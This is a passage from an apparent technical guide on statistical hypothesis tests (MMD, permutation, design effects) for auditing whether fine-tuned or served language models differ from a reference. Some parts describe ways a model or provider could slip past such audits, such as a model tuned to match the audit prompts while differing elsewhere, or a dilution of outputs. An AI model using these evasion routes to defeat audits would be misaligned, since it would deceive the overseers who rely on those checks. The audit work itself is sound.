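In the example of the nerve agent and the frozen program, where the refusal rates of 90% and 10% swapped, the pooled scores showed no difference. The MMD² is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 on each prompt and 0.64 jointly. In the case that the rank-based uniformity test missed, one refusal rate rises from 50% to 100% and the other falls from 50% to 0%. The MMD² there is 0.5 on each prompt and 0.25 jointly.

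Gao and colleagues state the relation without the factor 1/m. The omission does not affect the test, because the factor multiplies both the statistic and its threshold, but it matters when comparing distances from two audits with different numbers of prompts.

When the items are refusal labels, this test checks whether the refusal rate is unchanged on every prompt, a hypothesis between the full null and the score null. With whole answers, it can test the full null itself if the kernel is good enough.

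### Which differences a kernel can separate

MMD has all the usual properties of a distance except that it can be zero for two different distributions. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), the kernel must be *characteristic* to rule this out. A kernel that reflects only means and variances, for instance, is not characteristic, since distributions can agree on both and still have different shapes. With a characteristic kernel, a large enough sample will reveal any difference.

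The test may need a very large sample to detect a difference, as Gretton and colleagues show with a construction that carries over to language models. A fake model could store a million of the base model's answers to some prompt and reply by picking one at random. Its distribution would differ from the base model's, which could produce far more answers. But 1,000 draws from the fake model will contain no stored answer twice about 61% of the time, and such a sample is indistinguishable from 1,000 fresh answers from the base model. No test, with any kernel, can therefore reliably detect the fake model at that sample size.

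The choice of kernel is therefore a bet on the kind of difference that fine-tuning will produce. Four kinds are in use for text:

| Kernel | Similarity of two answers | Characteristic for text? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| All substrings | Sum, over every possible stretch of text, of its count in one answer times its count in the other | Yes |
| Hamming | Number of positions at which both answers have the same token | No |
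| Embedding | Closeness of two vectors that represent the answers' meaning | Only as far as the vectors preserve the text |

Exact match is nearly useless on long free text, although it can in principle separate any two distributions. Sampled answers of 50 tokens are almost never identical, so nearly every similarity is zero, both in the real data and in every shuffle. On Wikipedia prompts with about ten answers each, Gao and colleagues found that the exact-match test had a power of 4% to 5% against three kinds of altered model, while the Hamming test reached 79% to 100%. On programming tasks, where answers repeat more often, the power of exact match rose to 16% to 77%, still lower than Hamming's 32% to 100%.

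The all-substrings kernel treats partly overlapping answers as partly similar, and it is also characteristic. It is slow to compute, so Gao and colleagues had to estimate the test's power with this kernel from 20 simulations instead of 100.

With the Hamming kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, and it adds up the squared differences between the two models' frequencies. Even ten answers usually share some tokens at some positions, so a small sample is already informative. However, this MMD can't detect differences in how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, dangerous" the other half, while another model answers "Yes, dangerous" and "No, safe" equally often. Each word is equally frequent at its position in both models, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero.

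Position also matters more than meaning. If we treat each word as a token, "I cannot help with that" and "I will help with that" agree at four of five positions. "Sorry, I cannot help with that" agrees with the first sentence at none, because the extra word shifts the rest by one position. A fine-tuned model that only adds an apology to the start of its refusals could look very different from the base model, while one that complies in words close to a refusal's could look similar.

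Allowing for insertions does not necessarily help. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. With this kernel, the test's power was only 14% to 16% for Llama-3 8B. The kernel's value shrinks exponentially with the number of edits, so it is probably close to zero for almost every pair of long answers, much like exact match.

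An embedding kernel uses a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A Gaussian kernel, which decreases smoothly with the distance between two vectors, is characteristic for distributions of vectors. But it cannot recover information the embedding has discarded, so the test will hardly distinguish a safe answer from an unsafe one if their vectors are nearly the same. The auditor has to check on examples whether the embedding separates the answers that matter.

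### Finding the threshold by shuffling

No single table of thresholds works for T. Refusal rates of 95% and 85% on a prompt give an MMD² of 0.02, and so do rates of 55% and 45%. But with 100 answers from each model, chance alone produces a T above about 0.010 in 5% of samples if both models refuse 90% of the time, and above about 0.028 if both refuse half the time. A T of 0.02 is therefore significant at the 5% level in the first case but not in the second. For general kernels, Gretton and colleagues show that T behaves in large samples like an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables, shifted to have mean zero, with weights that depend on the unknown distribution of answers.

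They do derive thresholds that hold for every distribution, but these have to cover the worst case. For a kernel between 0 and 1 and n answers per model, one such test rejects if the unsquared MMD, computed with the i = j pairs included, reaches

√(2/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))).

At n = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.49. For refusal labels on one prompt, this corresponds to a difference of 34 percentage points between the refusal rates. An ordinary test of two proportions needs a difference of about 8 points if the overall refusal rate is 90%.

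A permutation test finds a threshold that fits the data, and a kernel lets it run with little computation. The tester pools the answers and computes the kernel once for every pair. With 1,000 answers per model there are about two million pairs, but if the audit has 50 prompts with 20 answers from each model, only 39,000 pairs share a prompt, and the kernel is zero for the rest. Each shuffle only changes which similarities count as within a model or between models, so it needs no new answers or kernel values. When prompts are repeated, not every shuffle is valid.

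In the earlier example, the base model gave five refusals, the fine-tuned model gave three refusals and two compliant answers, and T was 0.2. These ten answers can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 112 of them, both compliant answers land in the same group and T is again 0.2. In the other 140, each group gets one compliant answer and T is −0.16. About 44% of the divisions therefore match the observed T, so p is about 0.44. T averages exactly zero over all 252 divisions, as an unbiased estimate should when there is no difference. Only large values of T are evidence against the null hypothesis, so a negative T never leads to a rejection.

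If base answers are easy to generate, the tester can instead simulate the null distribution by repeatedly drawing two fresh samples from the base model and computing T for each pair. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for their main results, drawing from 15,000 answers per prompt from each reference model. When they repeated part of the work with shuffling, the power was similar.

### Quantised, watermarked and fine-tuned models

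Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves. Each test used 25 prompts, which were 100-character excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages. The models had to continue each excerpt for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The researchers drew 250 answers from each of the two models, an average of 10 per prompt. Some of the altered models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory. Others added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider later recognise its own text.

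Over five models and ten sets of prompts, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. That figure hides a wide spread:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |

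The last column is the false positive rate, which is close to the intended 5%. The test's power to detect 8-bit weights ranges from almost zero to 100%, even within the Llama family. With ten answers per prompt, power rose as the number of prompts increased from 1 to 100.

The Hamming kernel was best in small samples but was the worse choice in large ones when the change was rounding to 16 bits. Its power against this change was much lower and grew only slowly with more answers, whereas other two-sample tests eventually detected the change every time. Rounding apparently altered the answers in a way that token frequencies at each position barely reflect.

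The fine-tuning experiment is the one closest to an audit. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples of either the Wikipedia task or programming, and compared each checkpoint with the original model on separate Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 small updates), the test's power exceeded 50%, even for the model trained only on code. Power was higher and rose earlier when the training data resembled the test prompts. None of the prompts concerned safety, so the result shows how sensitive the test is to training in general. A team that has fine-tuned its model can expect the test to reject the null hypothesis if it collects enough answers.

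Commercial services often return plain text, so a tester may have to compare characters instead of tokens. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters lowered the test's power to detect 4-bit weights from 93% to 38%, and 8-bit weights from 79% to 30%. With 50 answers per prompt instead of 10, these figures rose to 100% and 96%. Collecting more answers from the reference model alone, up to 400 per prompt, helped only slightly. The best tests that used the reference model's probabilities had more power than MMD below about 1,000 answers but less above that, probably because they considered only the probabilities of answers that had occurred.

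Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 commercial services from nine providers, each offering one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each service with two references, the published weights at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision, and counted a rejection only if both comparisons gave a p-value below 0.01. They flagged a service if at least five of ten repeated samples led to a rejection. They also tested the smaller models on programming and conversation prompts, with a correction for the number of tests.

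Eleven of the 31 services failed, including all four from Amazon and all four from Perplexity. A single audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the published model, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test could not identify what the providers had changed. Across pairs of services, MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap on programming tasks. A larger distance did not always mean a worse model, since some services that differed from the reference scored higher than it did.

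### A less favourable result

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used almost the same test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found it much less effective. They also compared 50-token continuations of 25 Wikipedia excerpts with the Hamming kernel, at temperature 1 and a 5% level, with 1,000 shuffles per test and 100 simulations. Against 8-bit versions of smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than chance. For larger models, they mixed answers from the original and the 8-bit version, as a dishonest provider might. The power fell to about 5% when 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version.

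The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The 77.4% is a median that includes watermarks and 4-bit weights, while Cai and colleagues examined only 8-bit weights. Against 8-bit weights, Gao and colleagues found a power of 8% for Llama-3.1 8B and, in an additional experiment, 6% for Gemma-2 9B. They also found 100% for both 70B models, which fits the observation that the larger models were easier to test, but 79% for Llama-3 8B, which does not. Cai and colleagues do not state in their text which smaller models they used or how many answers they drew per prompt, so it is hard to say whether the remaining gap comes from the models or the sample size.

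The test does poorly on mixtures because diluting the altered model's answers shrinks the squared distance. If a fraction r of the answers comes from the altered model, the probability of every answer moves by only r times the full difference, so the squared distance falls to r² of its full value, or 4% at r = 0.2. The chance variation in T falls in proportion to 1/n, so recovering the lost power takes about 25 times as many answers.

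The same arithmetic applies when a team audits its own model and fine-tuning has changed one answer in five on every prompt, even though no provider is mixing answers. If fine-tuning has changed all the answers on one prompt in five, the average per-prompt MMD² falls only to a fifth, and about five times as many answers are enough. The MMD test is thus better at finding a large change on some prompts than a small change spread over all of them.

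Cai and colleagues add that the MMD between two copies of the same model can be large if different software runs them.

### Comparing meanings

The Hamming kernel is sensitive to wording, but an auditor may care only about what an answer means. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, designed a test that compares meaning. It takes k answers from the original system and k from the changed one, turns each into an embedding, and computes the cosine similarity of pairs, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. This gives one list of similarities among the original answers and another of similarities between original and changed answers. The test statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two lists, a measure of how different two distributions are. The p-value comes from shuffling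 the answers rather than the similarities, because all the pairs that include a given answer are correlated.

This test is related to the MMD test, but it compares the whole distribution of similarities rather than their averages. It also leaves out the similarities among the fine-tuned model's answers, which can hide a serious shift. Suppose any two refusals have similarity 1, any two compliant answers also have similarity 1, and a refusal and a compliant answer have similarity 0. If the base model refuses a prompt half the time, then half the pairs of base answers are similar. Half the pairs of one base answer and one fine-tuned answer are also similar, whatever the fine-tuned model does. The two lists of similarities therefore have the same distribution even if the fine-tuned model never refuses, so the test has practically no power. MMD² would be 0.5 in that case, because it also includes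 the average similarity among the fine-tuned answers. Real embeddings don't separate refusals from compliant answers this cleanly, but prompts that the base model refuses about half the time are common enough in safety audits for this to matter.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of several other models and found a significant difference for only two, SmolLM and Llama-3.1. By contrast, Gao and colleagues could distinguish models from different families every time. Different models may well give medical or other factual answers with much the same meaning, but a non-rejection could also reflect a small sample. Rauba and colleagues say that a non-rejection does not show that the distributions of text are identical.

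The choice of embedding can change the test's result. In another experiment they put an instruction like "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question and tested whether the answers changed. None of four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with each of three other embeddings. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the energy distance also made all four significant. A team that tries several embeddings and reports the one it likes can reach either conclusion, so it has to choose the embedding before it sees the results.

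### Comparing choices between tools

Some deployed models act as agents, which call software tools such as a calendar or an email service, and the user may see only the call. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies an MMD test to those calls. Each of its 20 test situations contains a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well. The tester repeats each situation 50 times and records which tool the model picks, with separate categories for a malformed call and for no call. Each repetition lists the tools in a random order so a preference for the first item cannot influence the result.

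The exact-match kernel equals 1 if two answers have the same situation and the same chosen tool, and 0 otherwise. This kernel failed on long text, but it works well here because each situation has only about four to six categories, so choices often repeat. T is the sum of squared differences between the two models' choice frequencies. It splits into one term per situation, so the tester can see which situations contributed most to a rejection. The researchers shuffled answers only within each situation, 1,000 times per test.

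The test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models and never rejected when it compared one of these models with itself. It also separated all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models. For a fixed set of 20 situations, the share of the 630 pairs that it detected rose quickly with the number of repetitions:

| Repetitions per situation | Pairs detected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 65.6% |
| 10 | 94.1% |
| 25 | 99.8% |
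| 50 | 100% |

At five repetitions, tripling the number of situations to 60 raised the detection rate only to 68.6%, so additional repetitions were the better investment.

Fine-tuning affected tool choice unevenly. The Hermes models were made by applying one chat-oriented training recipe to three base models, and each stayed closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models. A Qwen3 model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as those were from each other. A test on tool choices can therefore give a small distance after one kind of training and a very large one after another, and the distance need not reflect how much the text has changed.

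Wang and colleagues also blended answers from GPT-4o and its smaller substitute, GPT-4o-mini, which in effect checked the quadratic rule for mixtures. With 0%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the answers from the genuine model, T was 6.7, 4.5, 2.9 and 1.2 (in units of 10⁻⁵). Given the first value and the T of 0.75 measured without any substitution, the rule predicts 4.6, 2.9 and 1.3 for the other three. The test rejected at 40% genuine answers but not at 50%.

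The main advantage Wang and colleagues claim is robustness to hidden system prompts. Without changing the weights of five small open-weight models, they added one of three system messages: a single space, a one-line "helpful assistant" greeting, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. In these 15 comparisons, the Hamming test of Gao and colleagues rejected 10 times, the rank-based uniformity test 8 times, an MMD test on embeddings 3 times and the tool-choice test once. Wang and colleagues count all of these rejections as false positives because the weights had not changed, which is right for a customer who wants to know which model a provider is running. But a system message can change the distribution of answers, and rejecting the full null is then correct. For a safety audit, a change in answers matters whether it comes from the weights or from the system prompt.

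In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The test detected no difference between the two models on those situations (p = 1.00), but it did on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). A fine-tuned model can match the reference on every prompt in an audit and still differ on others, especially if its training data included the audit prompts or very similar ones.

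Preferences among calendar tools are weak evidence about safety, but the design would also work in situations where the model can, for example, delete a file, ask for confirmation first, or refuse. The categories would then be relevant to safety in themselves, and a few dozen repetitions per situation might be enough to detect a large shift. Wang and colleagues did not test such situations.

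## Whether the samples are independent

An audit with 50 prompts and 20 answers to each contains two layers of randomness, so its answers are not the independent draws that the standard KS and MMD thresholds assume. Someone chose the prompts, and then the model sampled answers to them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the layers by writing the score of an answer to prompt i as

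sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that prompt and εᵢ is the deviation of one particular answer. The total variance of the scores is the variance of x between prompts plus the average variance of ε within a prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise.

Prediction noise is independent from one answer to the next if the tester opens a new session each time. People cannot forget that they have already answered a question, as Wang notes, but a model with fixed weights retains nothing from earlier sessions. Exceptions include services that store and reuse answers, and memory features that carry earlier chats into new ones.

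A pooled test needs more than that, because two answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the pool.

### How strongly answers to one prompt agree

The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this resemblance:

ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + average variance within a prompt).

ρ is 0 if the model has the same average score on every prompt, and 1 if the prompt alone determines the score. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Each refusal probability is 0.45 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance between prompts, Var(x), is 0.45² = 0.2025. The total variance of a label with a 50% refusal rate is 0.25, so ρ is 0.2025/0.25 = 0.81.

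Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined which people language models name in their answers, using 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and found a ρ of 0.258. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. At temperature 0, ρ is close to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 30 runs at that temperature for each of its 225 short scenarios, or 6,750 in total. Treating all the runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, roughly the square root of 30.

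None of these figures concerns refusals, but Larsen's data suggest that ρ is high for refusals too. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the harmful prompts got the same label in all 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the published averages imply that two answers to the same prompt got different labels about one time in eight. Two answers to different prompts would have differed about one time in three, so ρ was roughly 0.6. The examples below mostly use ρ = 0.5.

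### Different prompts for each model

Suppose the team has old answers from the base model to 50 prompts, and draws 50 new prompts from the same pool for the fine-tuned model. Let σ² be the total variance of a single score. If the r answers to one prompt were independent, their sum would have variance rσ². Each of the r(r − 1) ordered pairs of different answers adds another ρσ², which gives rσ²(1 + (r − 1)ρ). Dividing by r² gives the variance of one prompt's average, and averaging over k independent prompts gives

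Var(mean score) = σ²/(kr) × (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call the last factor the *design effect*. With 20 answers per prompt and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. The KS threshold should then be about 0.20 instead of 0.061. This correction is approximate because ρ can differ between low and high scores.

The same 1,000 answers per model are worth far more if the team spreads them over more prompts:

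| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Equivalent independent answers | KS threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 95 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 0.14 |
| 250 | 4 | 400 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.06 |

Collecting more answers to the same 50 prompts hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent answers cannot exceed k/ρ (100 here), however large r becomes.

Ignoring the correlation causes many false alarms. An ordinary test of two refusal rates would use a standard error 3.2 times too small and report a difference between two identical models 55% of the time. In the KS test on continuous scores, chance gaps at the median alone would exceed the rejection threshold of 0.061 about 40% of the time. The test also checks every other score level, so its false positive rate is between about 40% and nearly 100%, depending on how the correlations at different levels relate to one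 another. Shuffling individual answers between the models does not help, because it breaks up the groups of similar answers that make the real samples so variable.

A tester who corrects for the design effect should estimate ρ separately for each model. Pooling the two samples makes a real difference between the models look like variation between prompts, which inflates the correction. In one comparison between languages in *Who Gets Named*, the design effect was 3.83 with separate estimates and 5.35 with a pooled one.

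Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing a prompt at random for each answer from a pool of, for example, 25, and treating that pool as the whole population of interest. Each pair of prompt and answer is then an independent draw from the same joint distribution, so freely shuffling the pairs gives an exact test under the full null. However, the conclusion covers only the prompts in that pool.

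### The same prompts, with no change in the model

More often, a team gives both models the same prompts. If fine-tuning has changed nothing, x is the same for both models on every prompt, so it cancels out of the difference. Only the prediction noise remains, so the true standard error is √(1 − ρ) times the one used in a pooled test.

In the example where the model refuses half the prompts 95% of the time and half 5% of the time, that factor is √0.19, or 0.44. With 1,000 answers per model, a pooled test of refusal rates rejects only if the difference is at least 4.4 percentage points, although 1.9 points would be enough for significance at the 5% level. The test's false positive rate is therefore about seven in a million instead of 5%. This is also why Zhu and colleagues' KS test rejected so rarely in their same-model comparisons.

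Multiplying by the design effect in this example would raise the standard error by a factor of 4, when the correct step is to reduce it to 0.44 of its value. *Who Gets Named* warns against this mistake. All four of its models answered all the prompts, which made comparisons between models more precise, so a design effect would have increased the standard errors of those comparisons when they should have been reduced.

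The MMD test has a related problem. A free shuffle may label 23 answers to the nerve-agent prompt as the base model's and 17 as the fine-tuned model's, although each model actually gave 20. With a kernel that compares only answers to the same prompt, this imbalance increases the MMD, so the shuffled values are too large on average and the test loses power.

Comparing two models problem by problem lets a tester detect smaller differences between them. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using two typical models that solve about half the problems. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach significance at the 5% level. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

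### The same prompts, with changes that cancel on average

The cancellation is complete only if the model has not changed on any prompt. If it has changed by different amounts on different prompts, another source of variance appears. For k prompts with r answers from each model, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference in average scores becomes

ω²/k + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(kr),

where ω² is the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' average variances within a prompt. More answers per prompt shrink only the second term. The number of prompts limits the first.

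Suppose the base model refuses every prompt in a large pool half the time. Fine-tuning raises the refusal rate to 70% on half the pool and lowers it to 30% on the other half. The full null is false, but the score null is true, because the refusal rate over the whole pool is still 50%. A random sample of 50 prompts may contain 30 of one kind and 20 of the other, however, and the average change on those 50 is then 4 percentage points instead of zero. A pooled test makes no allowance for this:

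| Answers per prompt | True standard error | Standard error the pooled test assumes | How often it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 points | 2.2 points | 22% |
| 200 | 2.9 points | 0.7 points | 63% |

With more answers, the test measures the average change on these 50 prompts more precisely, but this is not the average change over the pool. The rejections are false positives when taken as evidence against the score null, and collecting more answers produces more of them. If the 50 prompts were the entire pool, with 25 of each kind, the changes would cancel exactly and the excess rejections would disappear.

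The size of ω² after fine-tuning has to be measured. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two language models of similar ability answer the same questions. In one comparison of training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling. The two would be equal only after averaging about 36 predictions per task. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness. Fine-tuning could strongly affect refusals on a few topics and leave the rest unchanged, which would make ω² larger relative to the sampling noise.

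### Shuffles that respect the prompts

The most useful remedy is to shuffle answers only within each prompt. Under the full null, the 20 base answers and 20 fine-tuned answers to a prompt are 40 independent draws from the same distribution, so any reassignment that leaves 20 with each model is equally likely. The test is then exact for any statistic and any number of prompts. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this *within-block exchangeability*. Here each block is a prompt. If the two models answered different prompts, the right method is to shuffle whole prompts between the models, keeping each prompt's answers together, which relies on *whole-block exchangeability*.

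*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) used simulated data from families of twins and siblings to test when free shuffling fails. The false positive rate stayed at 5% unless both the measurements and the variable under test were correlated within families. In an audit, the variable under test is which model gave the answer. When each model has its own prompts, that variable is constant within a prompt, and free shuffling no longer controls the false positive rate. When both models contribute equally to every prompt, free shuffling does not raise the false positive rate under the full null, but it loses power.

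Restricted shuffles kept the false positive rate at 5% in all the simulations with exchangeable errors, and reduced power slightly when the data were independent. Winkler and colleagues also analysed brain scans from about 500 people, many of them siblings. Free shuffling found four small regions whose area or thickness seemed to be related to height, weight or body mass index. None remained significant when the shuffles were restricted to preserve the family structure. Lower power could explain part of that change, but free shuffling was not valid for these data because it ignored which people were related.

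A within-prompt shuffle is exact only for the full null. In the example with refusal rates of 70% and 30%, a shuffle test on the difference in overall refusal rates would reject about 23% of the time with 20 answers per prompt. Those rejections are correct for the full null, which is false here, but they are not reliable evidence against the score null.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, explain this kind of failure in general. Shuffling is exact if two distributions are identical, but testers often use it for a weaker hypothesis, such as equal medians. In one simulation, Chung and Romano drew 101 values from each of two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. A one-sided shuffling test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis of equal medians 23% of the time, and 22% of the time with 401 values from each. A tester may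 also conclude that the average has risen when it has fallen slightly.

Comparing averages is safer. For independent answers, shuffling has the right false positive rate in large samples if the two groups have equal sizes or equal variances. A team that compares 100 new answers with 10,000 stored ones may have neither. In that comparison, if the average toxicity is unchanged but the fine-tuned model's ratings have twice the standard deviation, a two-sided shuffling test at the 5% level will reject about 32% of the time.

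Chung and Romano's solution is to *studentize* the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error and recomputing both after every shuffle. The test remains exact if the distributions are identical, and in large samples it also has the right false positive rate when only the medians or averages are equal. In the simulation, studentizing lowered the rate to 6.2% with 101 values and 5.3% with 401. It was much less effective in small samples, where the rate was still 15% with 13 values from one distribution and 21 from the other.

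Their theorem assumes independent observations, but the idea also works with repeated prompts. For each of the 50 prompts, the tester computes the difference between the two models' average scores. The tester then divides the mean of these differences by its standard error, which is their standard deviation over √50. With many prompts, this ratio is approximately standard normal across the shuffles, and also in the real data if the average score over the pool has not changed. A test that shuffles scores within each prompt and uses this ratio is therefore exact under the full null and approximately valid when only the average scores are equal.

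### Swapping prompts, resampling prompts and single answers

The tester can also toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap all 20 of the base model's answers with all 20 of the fine-tuned model's. This too is exact for the full null. It is also exact if the prompts are independent random draws and every change is as likely as its opposite, as in the example with 70% and 30%. With many prompts, it is approximately valid for the whole score null, because swapping preserves how much the changes vary from prompt to prompt. With k prompts there are 2ᵏ possible swaps, so a two-sided test with five prompts cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06.

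*Resampling whole prompts* produces a confidence interval instead of a p-value. The computer draws 50 prompts with replacement from the original 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then takes all of both models' answers to each draw and recomputes the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. The interval is approximate, and it requires a fair number of prompts that represent a larger pool.

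The simplest remedy is to use each prompt once. If the team draws 2,000 prompts at random, gives half to each model and collects one answer per prompt, all the scores are independent, and the ordinary KS test is valid for the score null. A team that gives both models the same 1,000 prompts, with one answer each, can still use the standard threshold if prompts that score high on one model tend to score high on the other, although the test will then be more cautious than necessary.

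| Method | Exact for | Approximately valid with many random prompts for |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling answers within each prompt | Full null | Equal average scores, if the tester studentizes by prompt |
| Swapping all answers to a prompt | Full null; opposite changes equally likely | Score null |
| Moving whole prompts between models (different prompts for each) | Full null | Equal average scores, with equal numbers of prompts |
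| Resampling whole prompts | Nothing | Average change over the pool |
| One answer per prompt, different prompts for each model | Score null | (already exact) |

These methods determine the threshold, not what the statistic can detect, so opposite changes on different prompts can still cancel in a pooled statistic.

### Paraphrases, templates and conversations

Prompts may resemble each other as well. A tester who needs 500 jailbreak prompts often writes 20 templates and combines each with 25 harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to such families of related prompts, with m as the average number of prompts in a family and ρ as the correlation within it. Using the resulting smaller sample size in an ordinary formula for proportions is only a rough correction, because the design effect describes variances rather than the whole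 distribution.

The same paper gives an example of how repeated answers can obscure a result. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts only about half the responses were harmful. The card did not report the total number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would get one.

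Miller measured the effect of such groups on existing benchmarks. For a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, the standard error that allowed for the groups was 1.9 times the naive one. For two sets of questions about shared reading passages, the ratios were 3.05 and 1.10. An auditor therefore has to estimate the correction and can't guess it by looking at the prompts. These ratios are for the average score of a single model. In a paired comparison, part of the variation between groups cancels, and the correction depends on whether the *changes* agree within a group.

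When several prompts are paraphrases of one question or come from one template, they form a family, and for claims about a wider pool of prompts the independent unit is the family rather than the prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore resamples each question together with its six paraphrases. A tester with ten templates has ten independent units, however many prompts come from each. Shuffling the model labels within each prompt still gives an exact test of the full null hypothesis, that the output distribution is unchanged on every prompt, because the answers to each prompt are still independent draws.

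The turns of one conversation are harder to handle because they are dependent even after the tester fixes the opening prompt. In the second turn, the model responds to a text that includes its own first answer, so a model that agrees to help with a dangerous request in the first turn will often continue in the second. The two models also receive different second prompts if their first answers differ.

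The natural unit is the whole conversation. The tester can give it one score, such as the harmfulness of its worst turn, or compare complete transcripts with a kernel. Separate conversations with the same opening and user script are independent, and the tester can shuffle them whole. If another model plays the user, it must have the same instructions and settings in both samples. Alternatively, the tester can write the earlier turns in advance and sample only the last answer, which turns the conversation into an ordinary prompt. That design misses changes in how the model would have answered the earlier turns.

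### A shared judge

Scores from the same judge can also depend on each other. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated safety rate, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. In this experiment and another on political texts, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for choices such as the judge and wording.

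More data do not remove this error. In an experiment with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, Messing built 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one set of instructions. The intervals included the average over all judges and instructions about 95% of the time with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs. They had narrowed around that one judge's verdict, much as 200 answers per prompt give a precise result for one set of prompts.

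Messing's percentages do not transfer directly to a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one. If a judge is equally strict with both models, its strictness largely cancels. But a judge that marks down the fine-tuned model's new style will still produce a spurious shift, and Messing's calculation does not include such interactions between judge and model. Repeating the ratings with the same judge adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item, so ten ratings were worth 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. The same money is better spent on a second judge from another model family.

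### Prompt sets that are not a random sample

Several of these methods assume that the prompts are random draws from a larger pool. Miller states this assumption explicitly, treating the questions in a test as draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Safety prompts are rarely sampled this way. Researchers write them, collect them from earlier datasets, remove duplicates, and keep those that seem useful.

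The result then depends on the mixture of prompts the curators chose. Larsen sorted the 876 harmful prompts by topic with a keyword search and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Another curator might have included ten copyright requests and a hundred about self-harm. The overall refusal rate and ρ would both have been different, and no formula based on the 876 prompts can account for that choice.

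*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the exact questions in the set, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only generalized accuracy includes uncertainty about which questions are in the set. Wang considers benchmark accuracy appropriate only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem.

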